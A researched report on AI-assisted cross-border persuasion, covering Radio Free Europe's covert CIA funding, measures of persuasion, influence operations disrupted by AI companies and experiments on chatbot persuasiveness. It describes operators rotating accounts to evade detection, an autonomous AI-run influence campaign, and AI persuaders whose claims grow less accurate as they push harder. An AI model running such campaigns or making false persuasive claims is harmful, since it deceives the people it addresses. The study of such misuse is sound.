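# Private citizens using AI to persuade foreign populations

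## What counts as private cross-border persuasion

Private cross-border persuasion is an attempt by people not acting for a state to change the opinions or political behaviour of people in another country. Examples include a person writing to strangers in the capital of a hostile country to argue against a war, and a charity running a website for voters on another continent. The practice is old, but it stayed small for most of its history because reaching a large foreign public took translators, transmitters and usually a government's permission. For example, Radio Free Europe, an American station that broadcast to five communist countries in eastern Europe during the Cold War, had 32 transmitters and 1,637 employees and cost about $22 million a year, according to *U.S. Government Monies Provided To Radio Free Europe And Radio Liberty*, a 1972 audit by the General Accounting Office for the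 US Senate.

Language models have removed much of that cost. One person can now write in a language they cannot read, answer the replies, and keep thousands of such conversations going at once. A fair amount of evidence bears on how this might affect the recipients and relations between the governments involved. Most of it, though, comes from states, hired firms or exiles, and anyone applying it to private citizens has to know how they differ from those groups.

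### The definition

In *Persuasion*, a survey of the field evidence, the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) define a persuasive communication as a message from a sender who has at least a potential interest in changing what the receiver does. Their definition includes plain information but excludes payment and outright coercion. A truthful news bulletin can therefore count as persuasion, but a foreigner paying people to march does not.

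The kinds of foreign persuasion within that broad class differ in who is speaking, whether the audience can tell, and what the speaker wants the audience to do.

The speaker may be a private person, a group, a firm working for a client, or a state, and the name on the message doesn't always show which. A diplomat who writes to a foreign pen friend in their free time is acting as a private person. A student whose stipend comes from an intelligence service, and who writes what the service wants, is acting for a state. It helps to ask who pays and who could stop the message.

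Persuasion is open when the audience can see who is speaking and from where, and covert when the speaker hides or fakes this. Using AI does not by itself make a message covert. A machine-translated letter is still open if the signature is true. The plainest covert form is the fake local, an account or character, often AI-written, that poses as a resident of the country it addresses. Speakers can also give their true names but hide who is paying them, which is probably what the audience would most like to know.

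Some speakers ask only that readers consider an argument. Others ask for a vote, or for a strike in a country where the police arrest strikers. Calling for such a strike endangers the audience while the speaker is safe abroad.

The definition excludes both state broadcasting, such as the BBC's foreign service or the Voice of America, and covert state operations, because the speaker is a state, whether openly or under a false name. Influence-for-hire firms run accounts or plant articles for whoever pays, so whether their work counts as private depends on the client. Work for a ministry is state persuasion by proxy, while work for a rich individual is private.

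Exiles are harder to classify. An exile who broadcasts home from Munich is abroad and may have no state backing, but speaks as a member of the public they address. They have a claim to take part in that country's affairs that a foreigner lacks, and listeners may listen to them when they would ignore a foreigner. These differences justify considering evidence about exiles separately from evidence about private foreigners.

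### Radio Free Europe, private on paper

Radio Free Europe combined nearly all of these categories. Its parent body was the National Committee for a Free Europe, a nonprofit corporation that prominent businessmen, lawyers and philanthropists formed in New York in 1949. The committee was announced on June 1, and three weeks later the State Department sent a circular about it to 24 of its missions in Europe and the Middle East. *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic Offices* (1949) described the committee as a private organisation that would live on private contributions. It also relayed the reasoning of the committee's chairman, the former ambassador Joseph Grew. He argued that the Voice of America worked under restrictions because it was official, and that in a contest of ideas "there is much which private initiative can accomplish best".

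Americans heard for years that Radio Free Europe was private. Lipien's *Radio Free Europe's 10th anniversary* reprints a 1960 magazine advertisement in which fund-raisers asked readers for a "Truth Dollar" and described the station as "a private organization that depends on your dollars".

The National Committee for Free Europe depended mostly on the Central Intelligence Agency. The CIA's short history, *The National Committee for Free Europe, 1949*, calls the committee "the public face" of a psychological warfare project. An agreement of October 1949 made the committee autonomous, but "with due regard for the source of its funds" (Wilson Center, *Outline of the Understanding*, 1949). A second agreement set out how the CIA, under the name "Sponsor", would approve the committee's budgets (Wilson Center, *CIA-Free Europe Committee Memorandum of Understanding*, 1952).

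GAO found that Radio Free Europe's parent corporation took in $357.0 million between 1949 and the middle of 1971, of which $306.8 million (86%) came from the US government and about $46 million from public appeals. The government gave another $16.5 million for the running costs of the fund-raising arm, which had the same board of directors. That was about 36 cents for every dollar the public gave. Senator Clifford Case, who brought the funding into the open in 1971, told a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing that secret CIA budgets had paid "almost totally" for Radio Free Europe and its sister station, Radio Liberty, which broadcast to the Soviet Union (*Public Financing of Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty*, 1971). This slightly overstates the case for Radio Free Europe, since donors covered about an eighth of its funding.

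A station that has to close when the state stops paying is a state's station, however free its editors are from day to day. In June 1971 the CIA's acting director advised the head of Radio Liberty to prepare for liquidation unless Congress acted (Cushman 1971, *Letter, R.E. Cushman, Jr., to Howland H. Sargeant*), and the Free Europe Committee, which ran Radio Free Europe, got a similar letter. Congress found temporary money at the last minute, and the CIA ended all involvement in September 1972. There is still a decent argument for calling Radio Free Europe private, because exiles wrote and read its programmes. Jan Nowak-Jeziorański, who directed its Polish service from 1952 to 1976, said in an interview quoted by Lipien that the Polish staff had practically full independence and spoke "as Poles to other Poles". He may well be right, but this shows only that the exiles chose the words.

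The US government changed how it classified Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty to suit its needs. In 1967, after the press exposed CIA funding of a string of private organisations, new guidelines forbade covert federal support for the country's "private voluntary organizations". The 303 Committee, the group of senior officials that reviewed covert operations, then determined that the two stations were not private voluntary organisations, so the ban did not apply to them. Kissinger (1969) reported this to President Nixon in *Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty Excluded from Katzenbach Committee Restrictions*. Twenty years earlier, the State Department had told its embassies the opposite. The department's secret *Memorandum for the 303 Committee* (1969) describes the stations as having "used the cover of privately financed, non-profit American corporations".

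A state has good reasons to look like a private speaker. According to the same memorandum, Radio Free Europe got its transmitter licences from West Germany and Portugal as a private corporation, with no official acknowledgement of American support. Radio Liberty read out nearly every Soviet protest document it could find, which the Voice of America was reluctant to do because it was an official station. Outsiders may not notice the state's involvement. Holt, a political scientist who had spent many hours with Radio Free Europe's staff, still credited its founding to "a group of private citizens" in the 1958 study *Radio Free Europe*. After the CIA's role became public, communist state media brought it up for decades, and a former security director of the station told Brown (2017), in *From Propaganda to Journalism*, that nobody could deny it.

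Radio Free Europe was a covert state operation that got a minority of its funding from genuinely private sources. Its effects on listeners are evidence of what foreign messages can do, but much weaker evidence of what private citizens can do without government funding.

### Four invented cases

| Case | Who is speaking | What the audience can see | What the speaker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open letter-writer | A woman in Lisbon who writes to 10,000 Russians with AI translation | Her real name and city, and a note that software translated the letter | That they read her argument against the invasion of Ukraine, and reply if they like |
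| The fake locals | The same woman, running 500 AI characters | 500 Russians, none of whom exist | That readers come to think many of their neighbours oppose the war |
| The labelled chatbot | A foreign charity | The charity's name and country, and a notice that a machine is answering | That people bring it their questions and believe the answers |
| The hired agency | A firm posting for a client it does not name | Ordinary-looking accounts, with no sign of firm or client | Whatever the client ordered |

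The letter and the fake locals involve the same person, cause and audience. If only the letter seems acceptable, the reason must be that the fake locals disguise who is speaking or give a false impression of how many people agree. The labelled chatbot is as open as the letter but waits for people to come to it, which makes it less intrusive and also harder to study. The hired agency raises the same problem as Radio Free Europe, because nobody can tell whether its persuasion is private without knowing who the client is, and even the firm's own staff may not know.

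### How researchers measure a change of opinion

Suppose two hundred people write back to the letter-writer and most of them agree with her. This is almost no evidence that she changed any minds, because people who already agreed were more likely to reply. This self-selection is a problem throughout the study of foreign media. Officials wrote in the 1969 memorandum that most of Radio Liberty's audience was "probably listening through preference rather than by accident". If so, a survey showing that its listeners disliked the Soviet government would not show whether the dislike or the listening came first.

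Audience size does not show whether people were persuaded, either. From interviews with travellers visiting the West, Radio Free Europe estimated that it had 31 million listeners, more than half the population over 14 in the countries it broadcast to. The estimate may be roughly right, but it measures reach, and people can listen every night without changing their minds.

A better way is to compare people who got the message with similar people who did not. The letter-writer could pick 5,000 of her 10,000 addresses at random, write only to those, and have a polling firm put the same question to both halves. If 52% of the first half and 50% of the second oppose the war, the difference, called the percentage-point effect, is two points. She can credit it to the letters because she chose the addresses at random.

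Researchers often cannot randomise, so they look for a natural experiment, a comparison created by accident. For example, hills may block a radio signal from some villages but not from their neighbours. Between 1996 and 2000, cable companies in the United States added the conservative channel Fox News in some towns before others. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found the order was largely a matter of chance after accounting for certain other differences between towns. This let Kaplan and his co-author compare votes in towns with and without the channel.

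Percentage-point effects are hard to compare across studies, because in one study everybody may have heard the message and in another hardly anyone. The persuasion rate corrects for this. It is the share of people, among those whom a message reaches and who are not already convinced, whom the message changes:

f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

T is the treatment group, the people or places meant to get the message, and C is the control group. The symbols yT and yC are the shares of each group that hold the opinion, or take the action, that the speaker wants, and eT and eC are the shares that actually got the message. The symbol y0 is the share that would hold the opinion with no message, so 1 − y0 is the share still open to persuasion. Multiplying f by 100 gives a percentage.

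The formula follows from the assumption that the message converts the same fraction f of the unconvinced people it reaches in either group. Each group's final share is then y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's share from the treatment group's cancels the leading y0, and rearranging gives f. When nobody in the control group got the message, y0 equals yC.

If agreement in the letter example is again 52% in the first half and 50% in the second, but only 40% of the first half received their letters and nobody in the second half did, then f = 0.02 / 0.40 × 1 / 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%. Of every 1,000 people on the mailing list, 400 got a letter. Of those 400, 200 already agreed, and 20 of the other 200 were persuaded.

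The persuasion rate measures how convincing a message was, while the percentage-point effect measures how far a country moved, and the two can look very different. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of mailings that raise turnout by one point when only a tenth of voters received one and 80% were going to vote anyway, which gives a persuasion rate of 50%. In the Fox News study, the Republican share of the vote was 56.4% in towns with the channel and 56.0% in towns without it, yet a version of the formula adapted to vote shares gives a rate of 11.6%, since few people watched.

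DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the persuasion rate will vary with the message and the audience's prior beliefs. When researchers do not know who received the message, they often assume that everyone did, which makes the result a lower bound. Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee raised a deeper problem in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018). They define the rate causally, as the probability that a person acts with the message, given that the same person would not have acted without it. The usual formula can fail to measure this, because its first fraction describes only people who received the message because of the experiment, while 1 − y0 describes everyone. In the published abstract, Jun and Lee conclude that the common measure often overstates the true rate. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) extends the rate to natural experiments based on a cutoff, but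 the result applies only to cases at the cutoff.

Both measures are also net figures. If a letter wins over five readers in a hundred and drives away five who had been on the writer's side, both measures are zero. Backlash, a measured move away from the position the foreign speaker argued for, shows up in the total only when the losses exceed the gains. Otherwise researchers have to split the audience into groups to find it.

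### From sending to behaviour

For a message to change behavior, someone has to send it, and the recipient has to receive it, pay attention to it, change their opinion, and then act differently. Many messages fail at the early steps, even when no foreign censor blocks them. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe two examples. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, canvassers going door to door to urge people to vote reached only about 28% of the households on their list. In an online advertising test with more than 1.5 million Yahoo users, 64% of the group meant to see the ads saw them.

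The last link, from opinion to behaviour, is also weak. Someone may come to oppose a war but do nothing about it, especially in a police state, where acting can be dangerous. Behaviour can also change while opinions stay the same. In Chicago in 1924, a card reminding voters to register raised registration from 33% to 42%, a persuasion rate of 13.4%, and presumably changed few views about politics.

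The fractions at each link multiply, so the total shrinks fast. Suppose 4,000 of the Lisbon woman's 10,000 letters arrive and 1,000 people read them, half of whom already agreed with her. If she persuades a tenth of the other 500, and one in five of those 50 ever acts on it, ten people have acted because of her letters. With AI, she could write to 400,000 people for very little money, and the same fractions would give her 400. But spam filters and censors are designed to reduce the share that gets through.

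## What AI lets one person do

Persuading a foreign public requires choosing an audience, writing the message, translating it, keeping up any invented characters who deliver it, getting it in front of people, and answering those who reply. AI has made all of these cheap except getting the message in front of people, and most of the covert campaigns that AI companies have caught failed at that step.

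### Writing and translating

In April 2023 an anonymous engineer began building CounterCloud, a system that automatically rebutted Russian state media. It collected new articles from a list of outlets and selected the ones worth answering. ChatGPT then wrote a counter-article under the name of an invented journalist with a photo and a biography. The articles sometimes included made-up stories or historical events, and some came with a recording of a newsreader or a few fake comments. The engineer gave the system one set of views to promote and another to attack, and later extended it to write replies to posts on Twitter.

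One developer had the system working within a month, and it then ran unattended for three days. The project took two people two months, and the system cost less than $400 a month to run. At the reported rate of 20 articles and 50 tweets a day, that is under 70 cents an article. The developer also replaced ChatGPT with an open model, which anyone can download and run, and found that it worked almost as well.

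The engineer judged the output convincing about 90% of the time, but no outside readers tested this. The website stayed behind a password, and the system never posted its tweets. In *Hacking Reality*, a conference talk about the project, Banias (2023) presented it as proof that mass AI-powered disinformation is possible. The project did show that one or two people can produce such material for very little money. The engineer was tempted to find out whether anybody would read it, but decided against it because that would mean spreading disinformation.

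Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigates customers who break its rules. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic traced one to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that had used Claude to supply about 70 fake news websites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

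For much of this work, the agency took stories by real journalists and had Claude slant them for a particular country, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. Its main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its politics changed from site to site, so Anthropic concluded that the agency wrote whatever its clients paid for. Anthropic could not identify the clients. The 318 articles about Congo mostly took the Congolese government's side in its conflict with Rwanda, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work.

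One person can run a production line similar to an agency's. Anthropic traced another of the nine campaigns to a single operator in Gaibandha, a district of Bangladesh. The operator wrote a program that asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions, all for Bengali-language videos. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, and the operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. The stories favoured the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator aimed them at rural supporters with limited literacy and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

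Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for this campaign. It was domestic, so it falls outside private cross-border persuasion, but little in the method required the operator to live in Bangladesh. A foreigner would mainly lack a feel for what villagers there will believe, and it isn't clear how well a language model can supply that.

In both cases people chose the opinions and used Claude to express them in volume. A lone operator in Kenya did the same, deciding on the political message and then having Claude turn it into batches of exactly 50 tweets that read like spontaneous remarks by ordinary Kenyans.

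### Choosing an audience, keeping up characters and replying

Choosing an audience used to require a research department. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a platform that profiled Malaysian voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and looked for tensions over race, religion and royalty. People linked to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition movement in exile, collected posts from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They also had Claude impersonate a real activist in live chats with his contacts.

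AI sorted the data in these cases, but somebody still had to get it. The Istanbul company had millions of voter records. A private person abroad can use whatever data is public, which is a lot in some countries and almost nothing in others.

Older bots had trouble keeping up a character because they repeated scripts and stopped making sense when anyone argued with them. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether four language models small enough to run on a powerful home computer could do better. One of them, Gemini Nano, comes built into the Chrome browser.

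Olejnik wrote eight characters, each with a political position from far left to far right, a style such as empathetic or aggressive, and a tone such as sarcastic or analytical. He took 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Each of four models replied twice as each character in every discussion, first to the original post and then to the comment that the poster had picked as the most persuasive. This produced 11,520 replies. One of the four models then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on how well its style, tone and politics fitted the character.

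The characters held up well, with median scores of 4.1 to 4.3. Olejnik drew two main findings about behaviour:

- **The character mattered more than the model.** Differences between the four models accounted for about 5% or less of the variation in how well replies fitted their character and its ideology. Some characters were much sturdier than others. When the judge could see the whole conversation, and not only the reply, the empathetic moderate's scores rose by up to 0.47 points and the sarcastic right-winger's fell by up to 0.59.
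- **Arguing made the characters more extreme.** When the far-left and far-right characters replied to an original post, the judge marked 42% to 64% of their replies as extreme, depending on the model. When they had to answer somebody's argument, the range was 69% to 85%.

None of the models refused to write a reply. So someone banned from a company's chatbot can switch to a small model at home and probably keep characters almost as consistent. Olejnik suggests that this consistency could also expose such accounts, because an account whose tone and opinions never waver across topics may well be automated.

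The experiment involved no human readers. The only rater was one of the four models under test, although it gave its own replies the lowest fidelity scores, so it didn't obviously favour itself. Olejnik did not measure whether the replies would persuade anyone or pass as human. The experiment also covered only short English replies on one forum. Testing only in English is a serious gap for cross-border persuasion, because a small model that can imitate an angry American may be much worse at imitating an angry Ethiopian in Amharic.

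A year later, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) had AI run an entire campaign on a simulated social network. In *IO Factory*, they gave an AI manager a goal and a set of AI operators with accounts on the network, and compared the results with runs without the operators. The main runs had 10,000 simulated users and 1,000 operators, according to Olejnik's *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*. One campaign tried to raise both support for eating insects and trust in Russia, and another tried to lower trust in public institutions. All three measures moved in the intended direction.

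A simulation by Olejnik and colleagues shows that software can plan a campaign, post, watch the results and adjust without a person approving each step. It is poor evidence of how real people would respond, because the simulated users changed their opinions according to a rule the researchers had set in advance, and there was one propagandist for about every ten users. The researchers say their measure does not estimate real-world persuasion.

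There is better evidence that AI can carry on a conversation in a language the speaker doesn't know. Anthropic caught an operator aligned with the Chinese government who spoke no Arabic and spent several days trying to recruit informants in Syria. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and acted as an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the operator's side of the conversation for mistakes. This was spying, but the woman in Lisbon would need similar help to answer the Russians who write back to her.

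### Getting people to see it

Anthropic rated eight of the nine campaigns on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence campaign spreads. A campaign rated 1 stays within one community on one platform. Anthropic gave a 2 to campaigns whose material appeared on several platforms but showed no sign of catching on beyond the campaign's own accounts. A rating above 3 requires evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

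| Who ran it | Main audience | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian operator working for the Russian state | Central African Republic | 4 |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa, RT's worldwide viewers | Not rated |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Iran and several other countries | 3 |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Social media users, UN bodies | 3 |
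| A French advertising agency | United States, Brazil, France, Congo | 2 |
| An Istanbul technology company | Malaysia | 2 |
| People linked to the People's Mojahedin | Iranians at home and abroad | 2 |
| One operator in Bangladesh | Rural Bangladesh | 3 |
| One operator in Kenya | Kenya | 1 |

Most of the content drew little or no response from real people. The French agency backed its 70 sites with 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 others that posted comments, but it attracted few readers. Many of the accounts that followed it were fake. Anthropic says it caught this campaign early, which may partly explain the small audience, but the agency registered the websites in mid-2025 and so had at least several months to find readers.

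The scale is a rough measure of reach and does not measure persuasion. The Bangladeshi operator got a higher rating than the French agency because videos matching the operator's output appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond those channels, so an operation rated 3 can still have a small audience.

Operators reached their widest real audiences through established broadcasters. The operator in the Central African Republic wrote daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the capital that the Russian mercenary group Wagner created and funded, and arranged for the national broadcaster to carry some of it. In the Russian state media case, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles that ran on Sputnik's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti. An employee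 of another state outlet used Claude for captions and scripts, at least one of which went on air. Reach varied even among these outlets, and one of the Telegram posts that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had only about 2,000 views.

A language model could do much of the work of Radio Free Europe's employees, but it couldn't replace the station's transmitters, which a private person doesn't have. Anyone can post on social media for free, but an account with no followers reaches almost nobody, and platforms try to remove the fake accounts that would make it look popular.

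OpenAI found the same problem in 2024, when it shut down five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (Dark Reading, 2024) reports that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI said that its tools did not appear to have meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said in remarks carried by LAist that AI helped the operators produce more content and translate it, but did not help them distribute it, which was their main difficulty.

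Two years and several generations of models later, many campaigns still fail in the same way. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that a campaign from China had tried to turn Americans against new data centres, but had not spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. OpenAI rated it 1, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. In August the company banned Russian accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed group of experts in Israel with a website full of copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. This took a lot of work to build, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described its audiences as relatively small.

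Two campaigns have since done much better. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4, and they were the first campaigns it had placed in the high-impact range, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published was these employees' own research rather than AI text. But the operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to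 deny them. The operators also used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their bosses (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*).

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit nearly 100 articles and pitch them to real news outlets, which published them under the names of fake journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). Antoniuk counts seven fake journalists and about a dozen outlets. The same operators also posted large numbers of AI-written comments on social media, which got little attention.

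The Russian success is weak evidence of what one person can do, since it depended on a payroll and an organisation. The Iranian one is more worrying because AI has made it easy to write a competent article in good English or Spanish and a polite email to an editor, and the outlet already has readers. A private person could do the same from home, and the main defence is an editor who checks whether the contributor exists. Distribution is a real obstacle for anyone who starts without an audience, but a smaller one for someone willing to deceive people who already have one.

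Even a widely seen campaign may not change many minds. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion. That seems right. The ratings above come from AI companies, which can see operators writing a campaign but must rely on public sources for what happens next. The ratings also probably over-represent failures, because they cover only campaigns that were caught, and a convincing fake local might never be.

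### How few private campaigns are on record

None of Anthropic's nine cases clearly involves private people who set out on their own initiative to persuade a foreign public. Four of the operations served states. The lone operators in Bangladesh and Kenya addressed their own countries. The people linked to the People's Mojahedin addressed Iranians from abroad, but they were exiles, and they worked with a movement that has its own television and radio.

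The two companies come closest, and their status depends on who was paying. Anthropic doesn't know who hired the French agency. Somebody using the Istanbul company's platform asked for a million artificial views for an account belonging to Malaysia's prime minister, and the company sought a contract with the country's communications regulator, apparently without success. OpenAI has seen similar businesses. In 2025 it described a campaign behind a brand called Newstop Africa whose operators also made adverts for unlicensed online gambling, which suggested a commercial firm selling covert influence as a sideline. People who do this for a living may not care much what the foreign public believes.

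The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel gave millions of people a reason to address the other side, so it is an obvious place to look for private campaigns. The wartime campaign that Anthropic describes came from an Iranian state body, whose operator attributed false claims to American research institutes such as Brookings. We can learn little from it about private people in the same war. They may have written to each other in large numbers without breaking any AI company's rules.

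There are other reasons to expect private campaigns to be missing from the record. Anthropic publishes only its most notable and novel cases, which would exclude a person who writes to a few thousand foreigners under their own name. People who run a model on their own computer don't show up in an AI company's logs. *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, a report by the security firm Recorded Future, describes a Russia-aligned network of fake news sites that ran a model on its own computers. The firm's researchers could confirm that AI had written the articles because the published text included the model's remarks about its own rewriting, which a more careful operator would have deleted.

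Open campaigns are the least documented. Every campaign in this section hid who was behind it, which made it harder to reach people, because fake accounts have to avoid removal and fake newspapers have no reputation. An open speaker can give interviews, publish under a real name in a foreign newspaper, or ask readers to pass a letter on to their friends. These methods might work better than 250 fake commenters, but none of the cases above tests them.

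## How much AI persuaders change opinions

Most campaigns that AI companies have caught reached too few real people to show whether AI changes minds. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to read an AI-written message or argue with a chatbot. Right after a conversation, participants' agreement has typically moved about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most of that change disappears within a year. Researchers who tested a hidden AI persuader in ordinary use found a far smaller effect.

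### Messages, conversations and human rivals

Early experiments mostly tested single pieces of text. In an experiment that Josh Goldstein and colleagues published in 2024, Americans read either real articles by foreign propagandists or articles on the same themes by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The GPT-3 articles persuaded readers almost as well, so a foreign propagandist could have used AI to write articles years ago with little loss of persuasiveness.

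*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled that experiment with six others that compared AI persuaders with human ones. The seven studies had 17,422 participants, mostly from English-speaking countries. On average, AI and humans differed in persuasiveness by 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), which is practically nothing. Results varied a lot between studies, and seven studies were too few to explain why. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and three of the seven used GPT-3 or its close successor, so the average reflects models that are now several generations old.

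The largest experiments appear in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), by a team from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the chat, in which the model tried to persuade them of a position the researchers had chosen. A control group had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

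On a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, the average conversation moved participants 9.4 points further than the control group, and it moved those who had started out disagreeing 15.2 points. A 10-point average effect could mean that everyone shifted a little or that a few people changed their minds completely, so it does not mean that one person in ten switched sides.

Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5. A foreigner who answers replies should therefore have more effect than one who only sends letters, at least on the people who write back.

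In a similar experiment, published in *Nature* the same week, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned participants a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump (Waldron 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The American sample had just over 2,300 people, and the conversations lasted roughly six minutes (Bailey and Torres 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).

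Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The effect was smaller in the United States, perhaps because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump. The Polish result suggests that the effect is not confined to English-speaking countries. But the Poles were discussing their own candidates, no foreigner was trying to persuade them, and models probably handle Polish better than Amharic or Burmese. Participants in all three countries also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

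By 2026 the newest models had become more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in text chats with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was still more persuasive than the debaters by 4.6 points, and it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2.

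Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This fading matters less to someone who wants to influence a vote next week than to someone who wants to change how a country thinks about a war. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

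Some participants also acted on what they heard. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations made people more likely to sign real petitions, on topics such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament, by more than 10 percentage points. The conversations' effects on opinions and on signing were uncorrelated. In the last of the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with a control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new donation.

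These actions were easy and safe, so they don't show how many people a chatbot could persuade to sign a petition in a police state.

### Facts, true and false

The simplest explanation for these results is that a chatbot can produce many factual claims very quickly. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had their models use eight strategies. The best was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Psychologists have favoured moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which encourages people to talk about their own experiences, but both did worse than the plain instruction. Across the eight strategies, each extra fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

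Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points, so a private persuader who has no personal data about people abroad should be at little disadvantage in changing their minds. This also casts some doubt on how much the voter profiles the Istanbul company assembled would help persuade anyone, though they are still useful for deciding whom to contact.

The 2026 experiments limited the length and speed of the AI's replies to test more directly whether its advantage came from the number of facts it gave. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then, fell to zero. This isn't conclusive,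 because the limits changed more than the number of facts. But participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by more than their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat.

AI persuaders make many inaccurate claims. In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker, tested against professional human fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

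The false claims seem to be a side effect, since telling a model to use invented information did not make it more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", David Rand, who co-wrote both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. According to Waldron, Rand suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

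In the 2026 experiments, people whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. In all three countries in the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than chatbots arguing for the opposing candidates.

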